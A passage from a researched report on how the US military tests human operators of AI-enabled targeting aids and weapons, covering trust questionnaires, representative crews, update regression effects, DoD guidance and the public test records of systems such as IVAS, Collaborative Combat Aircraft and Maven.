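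Splitting the range time this way leaves fewer runs for each purpose. Soldiers may also keep the aid on because they assume the evaluators want them to. Testers can reduce that pressure, but probably not remove it, by telling crews plainly that either sight is acceptable.

### How researchers validated a trust questionnaire

IDA researchers developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) because testers had no standard measure of trust. Users rate nine statements, and scores run from 1 (least trust) to 7 (most trust). Four statements cover how well the user understands the system, including its capabilities and limitations. The other five cover its performance, such as whether it behaves consistently and whether the user is comfortable relying on its information.

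Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated the scale in two studies with separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both, the answers fell into the two expected groups, understanding and performance. Scores on each group also predicted scores on related concepts, which the researchers took as clear evidence that the scale measures trust. These results are good evidence that the nine statements are consistent with one another, but they don't show that a soldier with a high score will use a system more, or at the right moments.

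Like a self-rating of situational awareness, the understanding score measures only what users *think* they know. Testers can check it against the gunner's predictions of what the aid will display.

Advice from IDA, whose researchers support the operational test office, nevertheless favors established scales of this kind. In a 2024 presentation in IDA's *Test Science Research Document Library*, Adam Miller called validated surveys current best practice and noted that testers still widely use custom surveys they have not validated. With a homemade question such as "Do you trust the aid?", testers cannot know whether a one-point difference between two crews means anything. In an April 2022 summary, Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for "any human using any system", including for predicting when operators will misuse or neglect automation.

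### Whether trust scores predict what people do

The sorting game tested that last recommendation, and its results, published three months later, did not support it. Among the 294 participants analyzed, TOAST scores did respond to poor performance. After the first phase, scores fell among people with the 60 percent Helper and did not change significantly among those with the 90 percent version. But scores at the end of the game had essentially no correlation with the measure of reliance (r = −0.03).

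The sample was large enough to reveal even a modest correlation, but the measure of reliance was imperfect. It captured how sharply each participant turned to manual sorting as the penalties rose, not how much they used Helper overall. It was also based on at most 15 choices per person, with the penalties in random order, and Porter and Fealing suspected that the first few blocks had shaped later decisions. Trust and use may therefore still be linked to some degree, but the result does not support predicting reliance from a questionnaire.

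Participants' choices are more revealing. They sorted by hand in 56 percent of cases when the penalty for an error was 1 point and in 66 percent when it was 100. About a third still gave Helper the block with the highest penalty, where a single error was enough to lose the bonus. Even the better version of Helper had about a one in three chance of making at least one error in four objects, and the worse version had an 87 percent chance. Some participants may not have cared much about a 50-cent bonus. But a tester who saw gunners behave like this with friendly vehicles in view would have found a serious problem, whatever the gunners' trust scores.

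During the second phase, trust also fell about equally among users of both Helpers. The researchers could not tell whether the penalties or the loss of control over individual objects caused this. If it was the loss of control, an aid that crews can only switch on or off for a whole engagement might lose their trust even when its labels are good. The experiment provides less evidence on whether explanations help, because 120 people quit early and 63 percent of them came from the groups that received an explanation of how Helper worked.

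Participants took about 15 decisions on average to settle into a stable pattern of use, although 43 percent kept the same pattern throughout and 12 percent never settled. Gunners under pressure could take longer. Testers who stop after ten labels may be recording first impressions, so test reports should separate early behavior from later behavior.

Ranes and colleagues found that neither an aviator's general tendency to trust automation nor the trust reported after each trial predicted how much the aviator used it. The type of task mattered more. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 instances and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as high. If gunners behave similarly, they will accept the most labels when they are too busy to check them carefully, so testers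 should plant some false labels at the busiest moments.

Aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable, with no significant difference. This may reflect poor calibration, but five minutes may also have been too short to notice the difference while doing four tasks at once. Even the less reliable automation may have performed better than aviators dividing their attention. With only 17 participants, the study could also have missed moderate effects, including a link between trust and use.

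Scores were about one point higher for every 10 percent increase in use of the automation. Ranes and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that automation improved performance. But the aviators chose when to use it, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing gunners who switched the aid on with those who switched it off.

The aviation researchers left heart activity and eye tracking out of this analysis. They argued that physiological measures of trust mostly reflect arousal, which is a better sign of stress than of trust. The operational test manual calls for physiological assessments of operators. If the researchers are right, a gunner's racing pulse would help testers judge workload but could not show whether the gunner believed the label.

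### Trust in weapons that soldiers fight with

Sorting cartridges for a small bonus and playing a computer game for pilots are both very different from combat. In a related criticism, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the questions in standard trust questionnaires, including TOAST, are too general for weapons in battle. They add that the validation data came mainly from civilians or young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations.

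An Army laboratory works with the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the Pentagon set up in 2023. It collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop wargame to live fire with an armed drone and a four-legged robot carrying a gun. The laboratory wrote its own survey, which let soldiers say whether they preferred the AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly fire.

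The first version of the survey did not work well. The researchers analyzed which questions soldiers answered alike, using three events with 67 participants, and found four groups, one of which made little sense as part of a measure of trust. They concluded that the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once. A program office writing its own questions in the week before a test is unlikely to do better than a specialist laboratory did. The makers of the recognition aid would be wiser to use TOAST unchanged and score a few extra questions about combat separately.

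Live events can also end before researchers have the data they want. In one, 18 soldiers used the drone in three groups with different levels of success. Comparing the groups might have shown whether trust follows performance, but the exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The robot malfunctioned too, and only four of its six operators adjusted its sights and completed a round of practice. The laboratory had more control in a virtual environment, where it recorded 26 soldiers' performance and reliance on the equipment and surveyed their trust. It was still processing the program's data in 2025. A simulation like this could show whether soldiers who report more trust also accept more of a weapon's mistakes.

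## Which operators take part and when they are tested again

The result of any trial with the recognition aid depends on who the gunner is, and it can go out of date when the software or the gunner changes. A representative operator has the training and experience of the people who will use the system in the field. Instruction 5000.98 requires "typical military users" in operational testing, but programs have more freedom in developmental testing, when a company's engineers are much easier to find than soldiers from an ordinary unit.

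### Engineers, golden crews and veterans

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) repeats CDAO's advice to assess training on representative users, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". A golden crew is hand-picked and often has extra practice on the system. The advice is about training quality, but using these people would distort most other measures of human performance too.

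An engineer who helped build the aid knows that it always returns its best guess and that its training data contained no tractors. That engineer would do well on any test of mental models and would hardly need the handbook, but may be poor at telling a tank from a truck at two kilometers while a commander talks over the intercom. Testing such engineers would make some scores too high and others too low, so testers could not simply adjust the results downward.

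A trial that uses only golden crews can make an aid look safer, but much less useful, than it would be for ordinary crews. Suppose ordinary crews identify 78 of 100 vehicles with the old sight and 88 with the aid, and catch 12 of 20 false labels that testers plant. Golden crews identify 93 with the old sight and 95 with the aid, and catch 18 of the 20. The golden crews gain less from the aid because they had little room to improve. If the program tested only them, it might cancel a good aid, or field it without the training that ordinary gunners need.

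Operators bring habits from older systems. If the old sight drew a box only after the gunner had confirmed a target, a gunner who used it for years may read the aid's box as a confirmation. Psychologists call this negative transfer. But these experienced gunners may also be the most representative users when the Army first issues the aid, since most gunners will have used the old sight. Five years later, most may never have used that sight. Testers should include gunners with and without that experience and report the two groups' results separately.

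A crew can also become unrepresentative by accident. If the same four soldiers attend every test event for two years, they will know the aid's faults better than anyone who encounters it in a unit. Bringing them back helps testers measure learning, but each event also needs some crews who are new to the aid.

Even a well-chosen group has strong and weak members. The Department of Defense notes in the guidebook that people respond to AI very differently, and that one person's responses vary over time. It suggests reducing this variation by training operators or restricting who may use the system. If the makers of the aid bar color-blind gunners, testers can leave them out of the test, but the results will hold only as long as units enforce the rule.

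The guidebook also warns against requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans", because they don't specify whether the comparison is with the best human or the average one. A program can name the comparison group, such as gunners who have passed the standard course, and run them through the same scenarios with both sights. The comparison will still be noisy, because a slight change in the scene can alter what the software displays.

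Programs have to plan ahead to get ordinary soldiers for a test. According to the guidebook, a contract might need to require the government to supply "typical end users". Someone also has to prepare a safety release before service members take part. Engineers are easier to get, which helps explain why early results so often come from engineers operating the system, unless the program has budgeted for soldiers.

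### Scripted trials and free play

In a scripted trial, testers decide which vehicles appear, where and when, and every crew faces the same ones. This lets them compare crews and plant enough false labels to estimate how many a gunner catches. But a script also limits them to problems they have already thought of.

In free play, testers give the crew and an opposing force missions and let each side decide how to carry them out. The opposing force might discover that the aid labels tractors as tanks and park some tractors on a ridge to draw fire. Crews might stop searching the parts of the sight where no boxes appear. A gunner might use the boxes to find vehicles quickly but ignore the labels, which could be the best way to use the aid.

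CDAO recommends free play so that emergent behavior can come "from all agents", a demanding standard because the opponent must be free to act as well as the crew. If the crew faces only scripted targets, the exercise cannot show what happens when an opponent studies the aid's weaknesses.

Free play is a poor way to estimate error rates because a crew may meet only three false labels in two days, and crews that choose different routes will meet different vehicles. Testers also need to record every vehicle's position, or they won't know afterwards which labels were wrong. If crews stop searching outside the boxes during free play, testers can run a scripted trial with unlabeled vehicles there and count how many each crew misses.

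The Department of Defense adds that testers can infer little about other conditions from a good outcome unless they know that the decision behind it was sound. Suppose the aid labels a friendly truck as a tank and the gunner decides to fire, but the gun jams. The score sheet will show no friendly vehicle hit, and testers will count a dangerous mistake as a success unless they learn from an observer or an interview that the gunner meant to fire.

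### Bringing in users before the software is finished

The guidebook repeats CDAO's advice to put AI in front of operational users "early and often". Some of this work can start before a developer has trained a model. The guidebook recommends a human-factors evaluation of the concept of employment, the plan for how units will use the system, before the department compares alternative systems. To try out the aid at this stage, testers could add boxes by hand to recorded footage from a gunner's sight, have gunners work through it, and perhaps learn in a day that 12 boxes are too many.

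Users can then help check the training data. The guidebook calls for them to be fully involved in judging whether the data match the likely operating environment, because finding a mismatch late would probably be expensive. A gunner might notice that none of the images show a tank under netting or on a transporter, while an engineer might not know that these are common.

Operators also have a stake in how developers balance the software's errors. Developers can usually make the aid miss fewer tanks by letting it label more trucks as tanks. A unit expecting an armored attack might accept that tradeoff, but a unit in a town full of civilian trucks should refuse it. The Department of Defense advises testers to verify that the balance matches what users value, which generally means talking to them. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), a slide deck for the Pentagon's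 developmental test office, similarly recommends early prototypes and use cases that consider users' needs.

The guidebook is unusually firm that a program will have to redesign a model if people with the expected knowledge and training can't work with it in the ways they need to, "even if the ML component exhibits the desired performance". Under that advice, if the aid failed a trial with gunners, its makers could not defend it by citing 95 percent accuracy on stored images. But the advice isn't binding, and it matters only if the trial happens while they can still afford a redesign.

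### Teaming, trust and simulation in the two guidebooks

The February guidebook uses "human-machine teaming" for work in which the machine is more than a tool. An aid that labels whatever the gunner looks at is close to a tool. If it searches the left half of the view while the gunner searches the right, it begins to resemble a teammate, and testers have more to measure. The guidebook groups the measures under three headings:

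- **Team perspective** concerns what each member knows. The aid may detect a warm engine on the left while the gunner hears on the radio that friendly trucks are coming from there.
- **Cooperative behavior** includes handing over tasks. If the gunner takes over the left side, somebody or something has to cover the right.
- **Resourcing** includes power and computing for the machine and manageable workload for the person. The guidebook singles out the team's attention as a resource that people rarely consider.

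Researchers have some measures of perspective and cooperation. But the guidebook describes the link between team members' resources and the team's effectiveness as "relatively unstudied", so testers can measure a gunner's workload without knowing how much it will reduce the team's effectiveness.

Seven months later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) included a section on methods for measuring such teams, but it says the department's measures are not yet mature. A program that reported a single "teaming score" for its crews would claim more precision than the field can support. It could still count wrong shots, caught errors and seconds lost, and it should keep the raw recordings so that analysts can apply better measures when they exist. The February guidebook similarly advises retaining test data from the whole development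 history.

The September guidebook will be of limited help to the makers of the recognition aid. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act" and the automation of tasks for human-operated systems. The aid seems to be excluded on both grounds, and the headquarters software that nominates targets is excluded on the first. The guidebook does cover the munition that searches a valley for tanks. The Department of Defense explains that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user toward the designer, developer and tester. With the aid, the gunner and commander remain the last safeguard, so their performance needs at least as much testing.

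On calibrated trust, the Department of Defense notes in its February guidebook that some designs may produce more variation between users than others. Suppose gunners catch 60 percent of false labels on average with either of two displays, but individual gunners range from 50 to 70 percent with the first and from 20 to 95 percent with the second. The first is probably the better choice, because the Army cannot put its best gunners in every vehicle.

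The guidebook also says that a person who monitors a machine for unsafe behavior must remain effective when overloaded, tired or bored. A crew is unlikely to be bored during a two-hour range test with evaluators watching. To test how well bored operators perform, a program would need something like a long night watch in which nothing happens for hours and then one label is wrong.

Simulation makes such trials affordable, and both guidebooks recommend it. The September one favors "live, virtual, and constructive" testing, a standard military combination:

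| Type | People | Equipment | Use with the recognition aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Real | Real | Crews in vehicles on a range |
| Virtual | Real | Simulated | Gunners in a turret simulator |
| Constructive | Simulated | Simulated | Thousands of computer-run engagements |

Only live and virtual simulations include real people. A constructive simulation can show how often the aid would display a false label, but its simulated gunner reacts as its programmers assumed a gunner would. Testers can base the simulated gunner's rate of catching false labels on virtual trials, as long as those trials used representative gunners.

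A turret simulator also has to show gunners the aid's real mistakes. The Department of Defense warns that simulations may miss important failures if they don't run the system's actual software on the intended operating system and processors. If a stand-in errs at random in 5 percent of cases but the real aid errs mostly in smoke, testers can't find out whether gunners would learn that pattern. The government can use the real software only if it has bought the rights to it, so a contract decision can determine whether a realistic operator trial is possible years later.

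### When a better aid makes an experienced gunner worse

Suppose the developer retrains the aid after a year in service. In an invented sample of 1,000 vehicles, 800 are in the open, 100 are in smoke and 100 are partly hidden by trees. The old version mislabels 50 of them, mostly in smoke. The new version mislabels 30, which raises accuracy from 95 to 97 percent. But 20 of those 30 errors are on vehicles partly hidden by trees, where the old version made none.

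In a hypothetical case, an experienced gunner has learned to check labels closely in smoke and accept them at a glance elsewhere. A close check catches 90 percent of false labels, and a glance catches 10 percent.

| | Open | Smoke | Trees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels from the old version | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Those the gunner accepts | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| False labels from the new version | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
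| Those the gunner accepts with old habits | 9 | 0 | 18 | 27 |
| Those the gunner accepts after learning to check among trees | 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 |

The updated software makes fewer mistakes, but the gunner accepts about twice as many as before. The gunner also wastes seconds double-checking labels that are now reliable in smoke. Once the gunner learns where the new version fails, the update is an improvement, though only a small one by this measure.

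The February guidebook gives developers a reason to look for this problem, warning that average performance often describes machine learning poorly and that improving the average can make the worst cases worse. For systems that keep learning in service, it says that regression testing (rerunning earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything) must cover the worst cases as well as the average. A single accuracy figure would hide the problem, but the aid's makers will see it before release if they rerun the old images and report accuracy separately for open ground, smoke and trees.

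Images can show that the errors have moved, but not whether gunners will notice or how long their old habits will last. To find that out, testers need gunners who have used the old version for months. Recruits who learned on the new version, from an up-to-date handbook, might accept only 11 false labels, and their results would not reveal the problem. After an update, a program most needs veterans of an earlier system, even though they can distort a first trial.

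### Which document would require a new operator trial

Instruction 5000.98 comes closest, because it provides for follow-on operational testing of later changes, and that testing would need ordinary gunners. Under the AI manual, testers would then evaluate whether those gunners can predict the aid's behavior and react to surprises, both of which the update makes harder. But the test might never be held, because a program could easily present a rise from 95 to 97 percent as routine maintenance.

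The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies to the aid as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It requires appropriate testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive does not define those features. A switch that turns the aid off would surely count, but a gunner's habit of checking labels in smoke would be hard to call a feature of the system. The directive also calls for automated tools "whenever feasible", so a program could do much of this testing on a computer.

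Further testing depends largely on "operating states", which reflect the system's status, such as searching, labeling or showing a fault. Each new or revised state must undergo additional testing, and changes in how the system moves between states may require a follow-on operational test of the whole system. Both happen only as the operational test office directs.

This scheme suits software with distinct modes. If the developer added a night mode, testers would see a new state and could examine it. Retraining changes what the aid displays without adding a mode, so the list of states may stay the same. A tester could argue that labeling is now a "revised" state, or rely on the directive's instruction to identify "other relevant changes". Both readings are reasonable, but someone has to argue for them and the operational test office has to agree.

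The directive's provision on monitoring is a better basis for a new trial. The service that owns a weapon must provide for monitoring to identify when changes to the weapon's design or environment require more testing, so that there is sufficient confidence it will "continue to avoid unintended engagements". A gunner who destroys a truck, believing it is a tank, has caused an unintended engagement. If accepted errors rise from 13 to 27, the case for a new trial is strong. But the provision does not say that the additional testing must include operators, and a service that monitors only the software would see the software's errors fall from 50 to 30.

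Before an autonomous weapon under senior review is fielded, officials must also verify that monitoring covers changes in "use", which could include gunners checking less carefully than they used to. The aid is exempt from this review and would remain exempt after the update.

The directive's periodic review of training is less than a trial, but a handbook that still warns only about smoke would fail it. However, the directive doesn't specify how often to hold the review, and rewriting the handbook doesn't show that gunners have changed what they do.

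### Retesting operators after fielding

A gunner who has relied on the aid for a year may have become worse at identifying vehicles by eye, and so may catch fewer of its mistakes, even if the software has not changed. CDAO's framework calls for re-evaluating operators' skills and mental models after fielding. This is the clearest statement in the guidance that operators need retesting, but it is advisory. The framework also recommends that training continue and adapt as the system's behavior changes.

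The Department of Defense's February guidebook reports this recommendation but doesn't include it in the questions for tracking a fielded system that end its step-by-step approach. Those questions cover drift, diagnostics, retraining the model, and keeping the necessary staff and facilities, but not whether operators still understand the system or can still work without it. A program that used the list as its plan could monitor the aid for ten years without retesting any gunners.

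Monitoring operators in the field is harder than testing them on a range, because nobody may ever learn what a distant vehicle really was. The aid's logs therefore cannot show how many false labels a gunner accepted in combat, but they can show that gunners now confirm labels in half a second instead of three seconds, or that one company has stopped using the aid. Either change would justify bringing some crews into a simulator, where testers know the right answers. User feedback, which MITRE advises collecting regularly after deployment, would help explain what the logs show.

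Calling in crews for every software release would be excessive. The directive requires developers to show that they can reprogram AI quickly, and if an enemy adopts new camouflage, an update that waits three months for range time may arrive too late. CDAO recommends setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention after fielding, and the makers of the aid could set one for operator trials. For example, the program might run a trial whenever the error rate rises by five percentage points in any condition where gunners are trained to trust the labels. The retrained aid would exceed that limit among trees, but a fix that only sped up the display would not. The program could warn crews about the trees at once and give the update to one company first, while a dozen experienced gunners tried it in a simulator. It would also need to check crews' skills separately and regularly, since they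 can fade without any update to trigger a trial.

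## What public records show programs have done

A program has followed the guidance on human-system integration if its test strategy includes measures of how people perform with the system, representative operators have used the system in a realistic test, testers have reported the results, and the program has acted on them.

If the makers of the recognition aid promised to count the false labels that gunners accept, but ran the trial with their own engineers, they would get a yes on only the first question. If they instead ran the trial with ordinary crews, found that the crews accepted most of the false labels, and fielded the aid unchanged, they would get a yes on the first two. A "no" is not always a violation, because the questions draw on CDAO's advice as well as on binding rules.

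A program that tested in 2022 or in the summer of 2024 may have neglected its operators, but it could not have violated the AI manual, which came out in December 2024. The operational test office (DOT&E) called the manual "forthcoming" in its review of fiscal year 2024, which ended that September (DOT&E's *Executive Summary*).

### How officials judged the practice

CDAO's April 2024 framework describes human-systems integration as "often an afterthought" in test strategies. No official has made the point more directly, and CDAO was in a good position to know because it worked with programs. But "often" doesn't show how many test strategies had this problem, and CDAO had a reason to stress it because it was introducing its own remedy.

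A year earlier, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study of the Department of the Air Force, had reached a similar view. Its independent committee listed emphasis on human-systems integration, "such as for human-AI teaming", among the areas where the department fell short. The committee wanted a senior advocate for AI testing who could make changes on behalf of the Secretary and the service chiefs, and who had "extensive experience with human-systems integration" as well as with AI and testing. It also compared the department to traditional companies that are only beginning to adopt AI. Inexperience therefore probably explains part of the gap, since a service that has tested few AI systems will not have tested many with their operators.

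In 2023 slides from the operational test office, Alexander warned that the services might field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate testing. The office's research priorities were defining adequate testing, handling systems that change over time, finding new metrics for the department's ethical guidance, and cyber testing. None dealt specifically with operators, although the new metrics could have included some measures of operator performance. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the office, in its annual report for fiscal year 2024, still found testers short of the facilities, tools and expertise they needed for AI and other emerging technologies. The office expected its new manuals to help.

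All of these judgments came before the AI manual had time to change anything. Singh and Szajnfarber made their criticism of testing in September 2025, nine months after the manual appeared, and added that AI research often fails to consider how people incorporate AI into their work. They described the field in general and did not audit any programs.

### The annual reports in total

DOT&E's yearly report to Congress comes closest to a public record of what programs did. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers October 2024 to September 2025, so the AI manual was in force for most of the period. In the introduction, the office discusses human-systems integration and argues that "hardware and software alone cannot accomplish missions". It considers characterizing usability and operators' workload, fatigue and frustration more critical than ever as the department uses more AI.

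The office adds that surveys are "often the only means to evaluate these issues". That is probably true for frustration, but it overstates the case for usability and workload, because testers can time tasks and count missed radio calls. If programs follow this passage, many could answer yes to the first question with little more than a questionnaire.

During the year the office approved 28 test strategies and 87 test plans, and rejected one of each. Both rejections concerned a lack of resources for checking models and simulations. The office often attached conditions to its approvals. The common ones it lists, none of which concern operators, are testing all intended capabilities, adding resources or events, validating models, completing plans for survivability, and covering more environments, such as the Arctic.

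This could be because the strategies already had adequate human measures or because reviewers accepted weak ones. CDAO's remark about afterthoughts makes the second explanation more plausible, but CDAO was writing about AI, and the 28 strategies covered systems of all kinds. The list also includes only common conditions, so the office could have required better human measures from a few programs without listing that condition.

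Test results provide better evidence that someone examined human-system integration. The office lists "deficient human systems integration" among the common problems that testing uncovered, along with insufficient training and technical manuals. Testers can't find such faults unless they observe people using the equipment. So at least some programs measured something about their operators, and carried a poor design as far as operational testing, where testers found it.

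The office judged 3 of 13 systems (23 percent) operationally suitable, compared with 77 of 159 (48 percent) over the previous nine years. Thirteen is a small sample, and even if the true rate had stayed at 48 percent, three or fewer systems would be judged suitable about one time in 17. Suitability also covers much more than the human interface. The office attributed the ten shortfalls to reliability, availability, safety and training, and did not report how many involved AI.

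In 10 of 28 evaluation reports, it lacked the data to judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. Of 26 test efforts it assessed, it found 16 adequate, 6 partially adequate and 4 inadequate. One reason it gave was a lack of operational testing before early fielding.

### Five systems

The totals mix oil tankers and helicopters with software, so they can't show how programs treat people who work with AI. Five individual systems get closer to that:

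| System | Role of AI or autonomy | Operators in a realistic test | Results in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry goggles (IVAS) | Minor in the versions soldiers tested | Yes in 2022; the Army canceled the test of the last version | Summaries and audit findings |
| Air Launched Effects drones | Central | None reported under DOT&E's oversight; soldiers tried a short-range type in 2025 | No measurements |
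| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Central | An experimental unit is flying them | News accounts |
| Cloud-Based Command and Control | Unclear, but includes automated decision aids | Assessment in September 2025 | Adequacy of the test, but no findings in the annual report |
| Maven Smart System | Central | Unknown | One classified evaluation |

The table has no column for the first question because the five test strategies are not public.

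Neither Maven nor Collaborative Combat Aircraft has an entry in the 2025 annual report. Their absence is weak evidence about either program, because the office had 173 systems under oversight at the end of that fiscal year and its report has fewer than 90 program entries. A program without an entry may be on the oversight list, under some other form of review, or tested by its own service.

### Goggles that soldiers tested for three years

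The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, consists of goggles, a body-worn computer and a radio for each infantry soldier. It overlays the scene with thermal and low-light images, a compass, mapping software and the view from the soldier's rifle sight. AI is not its main feature, and the operational test office mentions none in its descriptions. The program is useful here because its public record of user trials is unusually long.

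In June 2022, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, wore the first version in two 72-hour company-level missions. DOT&E had approved the plan and found the demonstration adequate to assess operational performance, reliability and user acceptance. An earlier event with soldiers had also covered human factors and training. The length of the missions mattered because a soldier may tolerate a heavy helmet, or a recognition aid whose boxes flicker, for an hour but stop using it on the second night.

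The office reported deficiencies that October. Over the following year, Microsoft, then the contractor, changed the software to improve reliability and the version 1.1 hardware to improve performance in low light. The Army deferred the other corrections to a redesigned version 1.2, according to DOT&E's fiscal year 2023 entry, *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*.

Version 1.2 never had an operational test. In August 2024, two infantry squads tried it at a base in Washington State, in an assessment that Army leaders had ordered the month before. The program manager wanted to know whether the new shape worked with soldiers' weapons, whether the sensors met their requirements, and whether the network could support robots. Only the first question is mainly about the user. DOT&E observed parts of the event and noted that the program's trials that year were not meant to take place in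 an operationally representative environment. DOT&E had already recommended that the Army submit an updated test strategy for version 1.2, and had to repeat the recommendation.

A proper operational assessment was due in April 2025, but that month the Army canceled it and approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to the defense company Anduril. DOT&E reported that the Army did not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS.

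GAO found that the redesigned version 1.2 did not adequately fix the problems users had reported in the two earlier versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)*. These included the extra weight on the helmet and poor performance in low light, which the 2023 hardware changes were supposed to improve. GAO also reported that all three versions were unready for fielding and would stay in storage after an investment of nearly $2 billion, according to Seck's *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals*.

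The Army clearly tested IVAS with soldiers, at least the first version, and the results were reported. Its record of acting on those results is mixed. It redesigned the goggles in response to soldiers' complaints but did not fix enough of the problems, and it then declined to field the product. Declining to field a poor system is one way of acting on a test, though a very expensive one. The canceled assessment does not show that the Army broke a rule, because the program ended before the Army had to decide on production. Most of the trials also took place before the AI manual existed.

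The replacement, Soldier Borne Mission Command, may depend much more on AI. Before taking over the contract, Anduril had announced plans to add its Lattice software to IVAS. The Congressional Research Service quotes the company's description of Lattice as using computer vision and machine learning to "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator’s vicinity". The goggles would then closely resemble the gunner's recognition aid, and testing their weight and night vision would not be enough, because soldiers could be comfortable in them and still believe a false label. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might ask for the results of user acceptance assessments or require them for the new system, but user acceptance is a weak standard for software that classifies targets.

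### Drones launched from aircraft

Air Launched Effects are expendable drones that Army aircraft release to find enemy air defenses, act as decoys, jam communications or attack. The aircraft carries the prototype in a canister for Anduril's Altius, the drone that Noah Tan cited as able to carry out a whole attack by itself. Several drones can work as a swarm and redistribute tasks when they lose a drone. DOT&E says they carry out missions consistent with the commander's intent "without requiring direct intervention from a manned operator".

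Testing whether operators can predict what such a system will do would be especially informative, because operators who predict badly cannot exercise much judgment when they decide to launch. Testers could remove one drone from a simulated swarm, pause the simulation, and ask the operator which of the others will take over its task and whether any will now attack. They could then resume the simulation and compare the operator's answers with what the drones do.

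The public record contains no sign of such a test, but it doesn't rule one out. The Army canceled an operational demonstration scheduled for the summer of 2024 because the technology was immature. It then extended the program from three years to five and aimed for a demonstration in the summer of 2026, according to DOT&E's *Future Unmanned Aircraft System*. In July 2025, the Army moved the program to a faster route for urgent needs, so the operational test office dropped it from oversight.

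The U.S. Army's *Launched Effects Program Accelerates Battlefield Reach* describes an August 2025 demonstration of short-range Launched Effects at Joint Base Lewis-McChord, where operational units used the technology in a realistic field environment for the first time. Soldiers tested the systems, refined their tactics and gave feedback, which the Army said would influence the program's requirements.

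That sounds like what CDAO recommends, and the soldiers were the right people to ask. But the Army's account doesn't include the number of participants, any measure of human performance, or any findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether the soldiers understood the drones or merely liked them. Canceling the demonstration does not amount to avoidance, because testing an immature drone with a full unit would have wasted the unit's time. It is more troubling that the office stopped monitoring the program just before soldiers began to use its products in the field.

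### Uncrewed fighters and "operator orientation"

In June 2025, the Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that it intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, the unit began with "a bunch of whiteboard ideas" about tactics and was waiting to try them with the aircraft. An official named Jensen described a shift from developmental testing to experimental operations, in which the service would be learning instead of "worrying about validation and verification of system requirements".

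Jensen did not mention initial operational testing, the usual next step for an Air Force program. Another official, White, told reporters that the omission was deliberate. White hesitated even to call the unit's work flight testing and preferred "operator orientation, because these are the operators".

This approach lets operators use the aircraft while the Air Force can still change them, and gives them more freedom than a scripted trial would. If a pilot finds two uncrewed wingmen harder to manage than one, the unit may learn this years before a formal test would have shown it. In April 2026 the unit completed an exercise of several sorties at Edwards Air Force Base in California, testing operational procedures and the logistics of sustaining the aircraft in contested areas (Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* (2026)).

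But orientation can't replace a test, because the unit's members become less representative of an ordinary squadron as they learn, and free-form experiments don't produce a reliable error rate. Neither account mentions measurements of workload or of how far pilots rely on the aircraft's decisions, though the unit may be taking them without publicizing them. White's comments also don't rule out initial operational testing later, so they show a change of priorities rather than a breach of the rules.

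### Command software

Cloud-Based Command and Control, part of the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, gives air defense staff at four American sectors and one Canadian sector a single picture of the aircraft around them. DOT&E says it includes "automated decision aids" but does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the AI manual applies.

The program's testing has followed much of the advice about starting early. The Air Force has tested a new release every quarter since June 2023. The first eight tests were developmental, and a detachment of the service's operational test agency observed all of them. In September 2025 the detachment carried out an operational assessment of the ninth release under a plan that the operational test office had approved. The service had postponed the assessment by about a year because the software was immature. The office considered the assessment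 adequate to inform a decision by the commands responsible for defending North America on whether to accept the software for operations, and to show how close the software was to initial operational testing.

The entry does not describe the people at the consoles or what testers measured about them. The two dates it gives are hard to reconcile with the third question. The commands were due to decide between October and December 2025, and the office planned to publish its report between January and March 2026. The detachment may well have briefed the commands on its results beforehand, but the independent evaluation would have arrived after the decision.

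The office approved the system's test strategy in August 2024, four months before the AI manual began to require a human-machine teaming evaluation strategy. If the approved document lacks one, the program did not ignore the requirement, though leaving it out of a later update would be harder to excuse.

Maven Smart System is the most widely used of the five, and the public knows the least about its testing with operators. All the combatant commands, which run American military operations around the world, use this AI software to analyze intelligence and operations data. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems and was spreading to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting.

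Each new use brings new operators and new kinds of error. An intelligence analyst who has learned to doubt a faint object in a satellite image has not learned when to doubt a forecast of spare parts, and a logistics officer may have learned neither. Testers would therefore learn little about one of these jobs from a trial in the other.

The Department of War Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* examines how the agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, has integrated the Maven software. The report contains one recommendation, which remains open. The findings and the recommendation are classified, so the public cannot tell whether they concern operators, computer networks or contracts.

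### What auditors and testers found elsewhere

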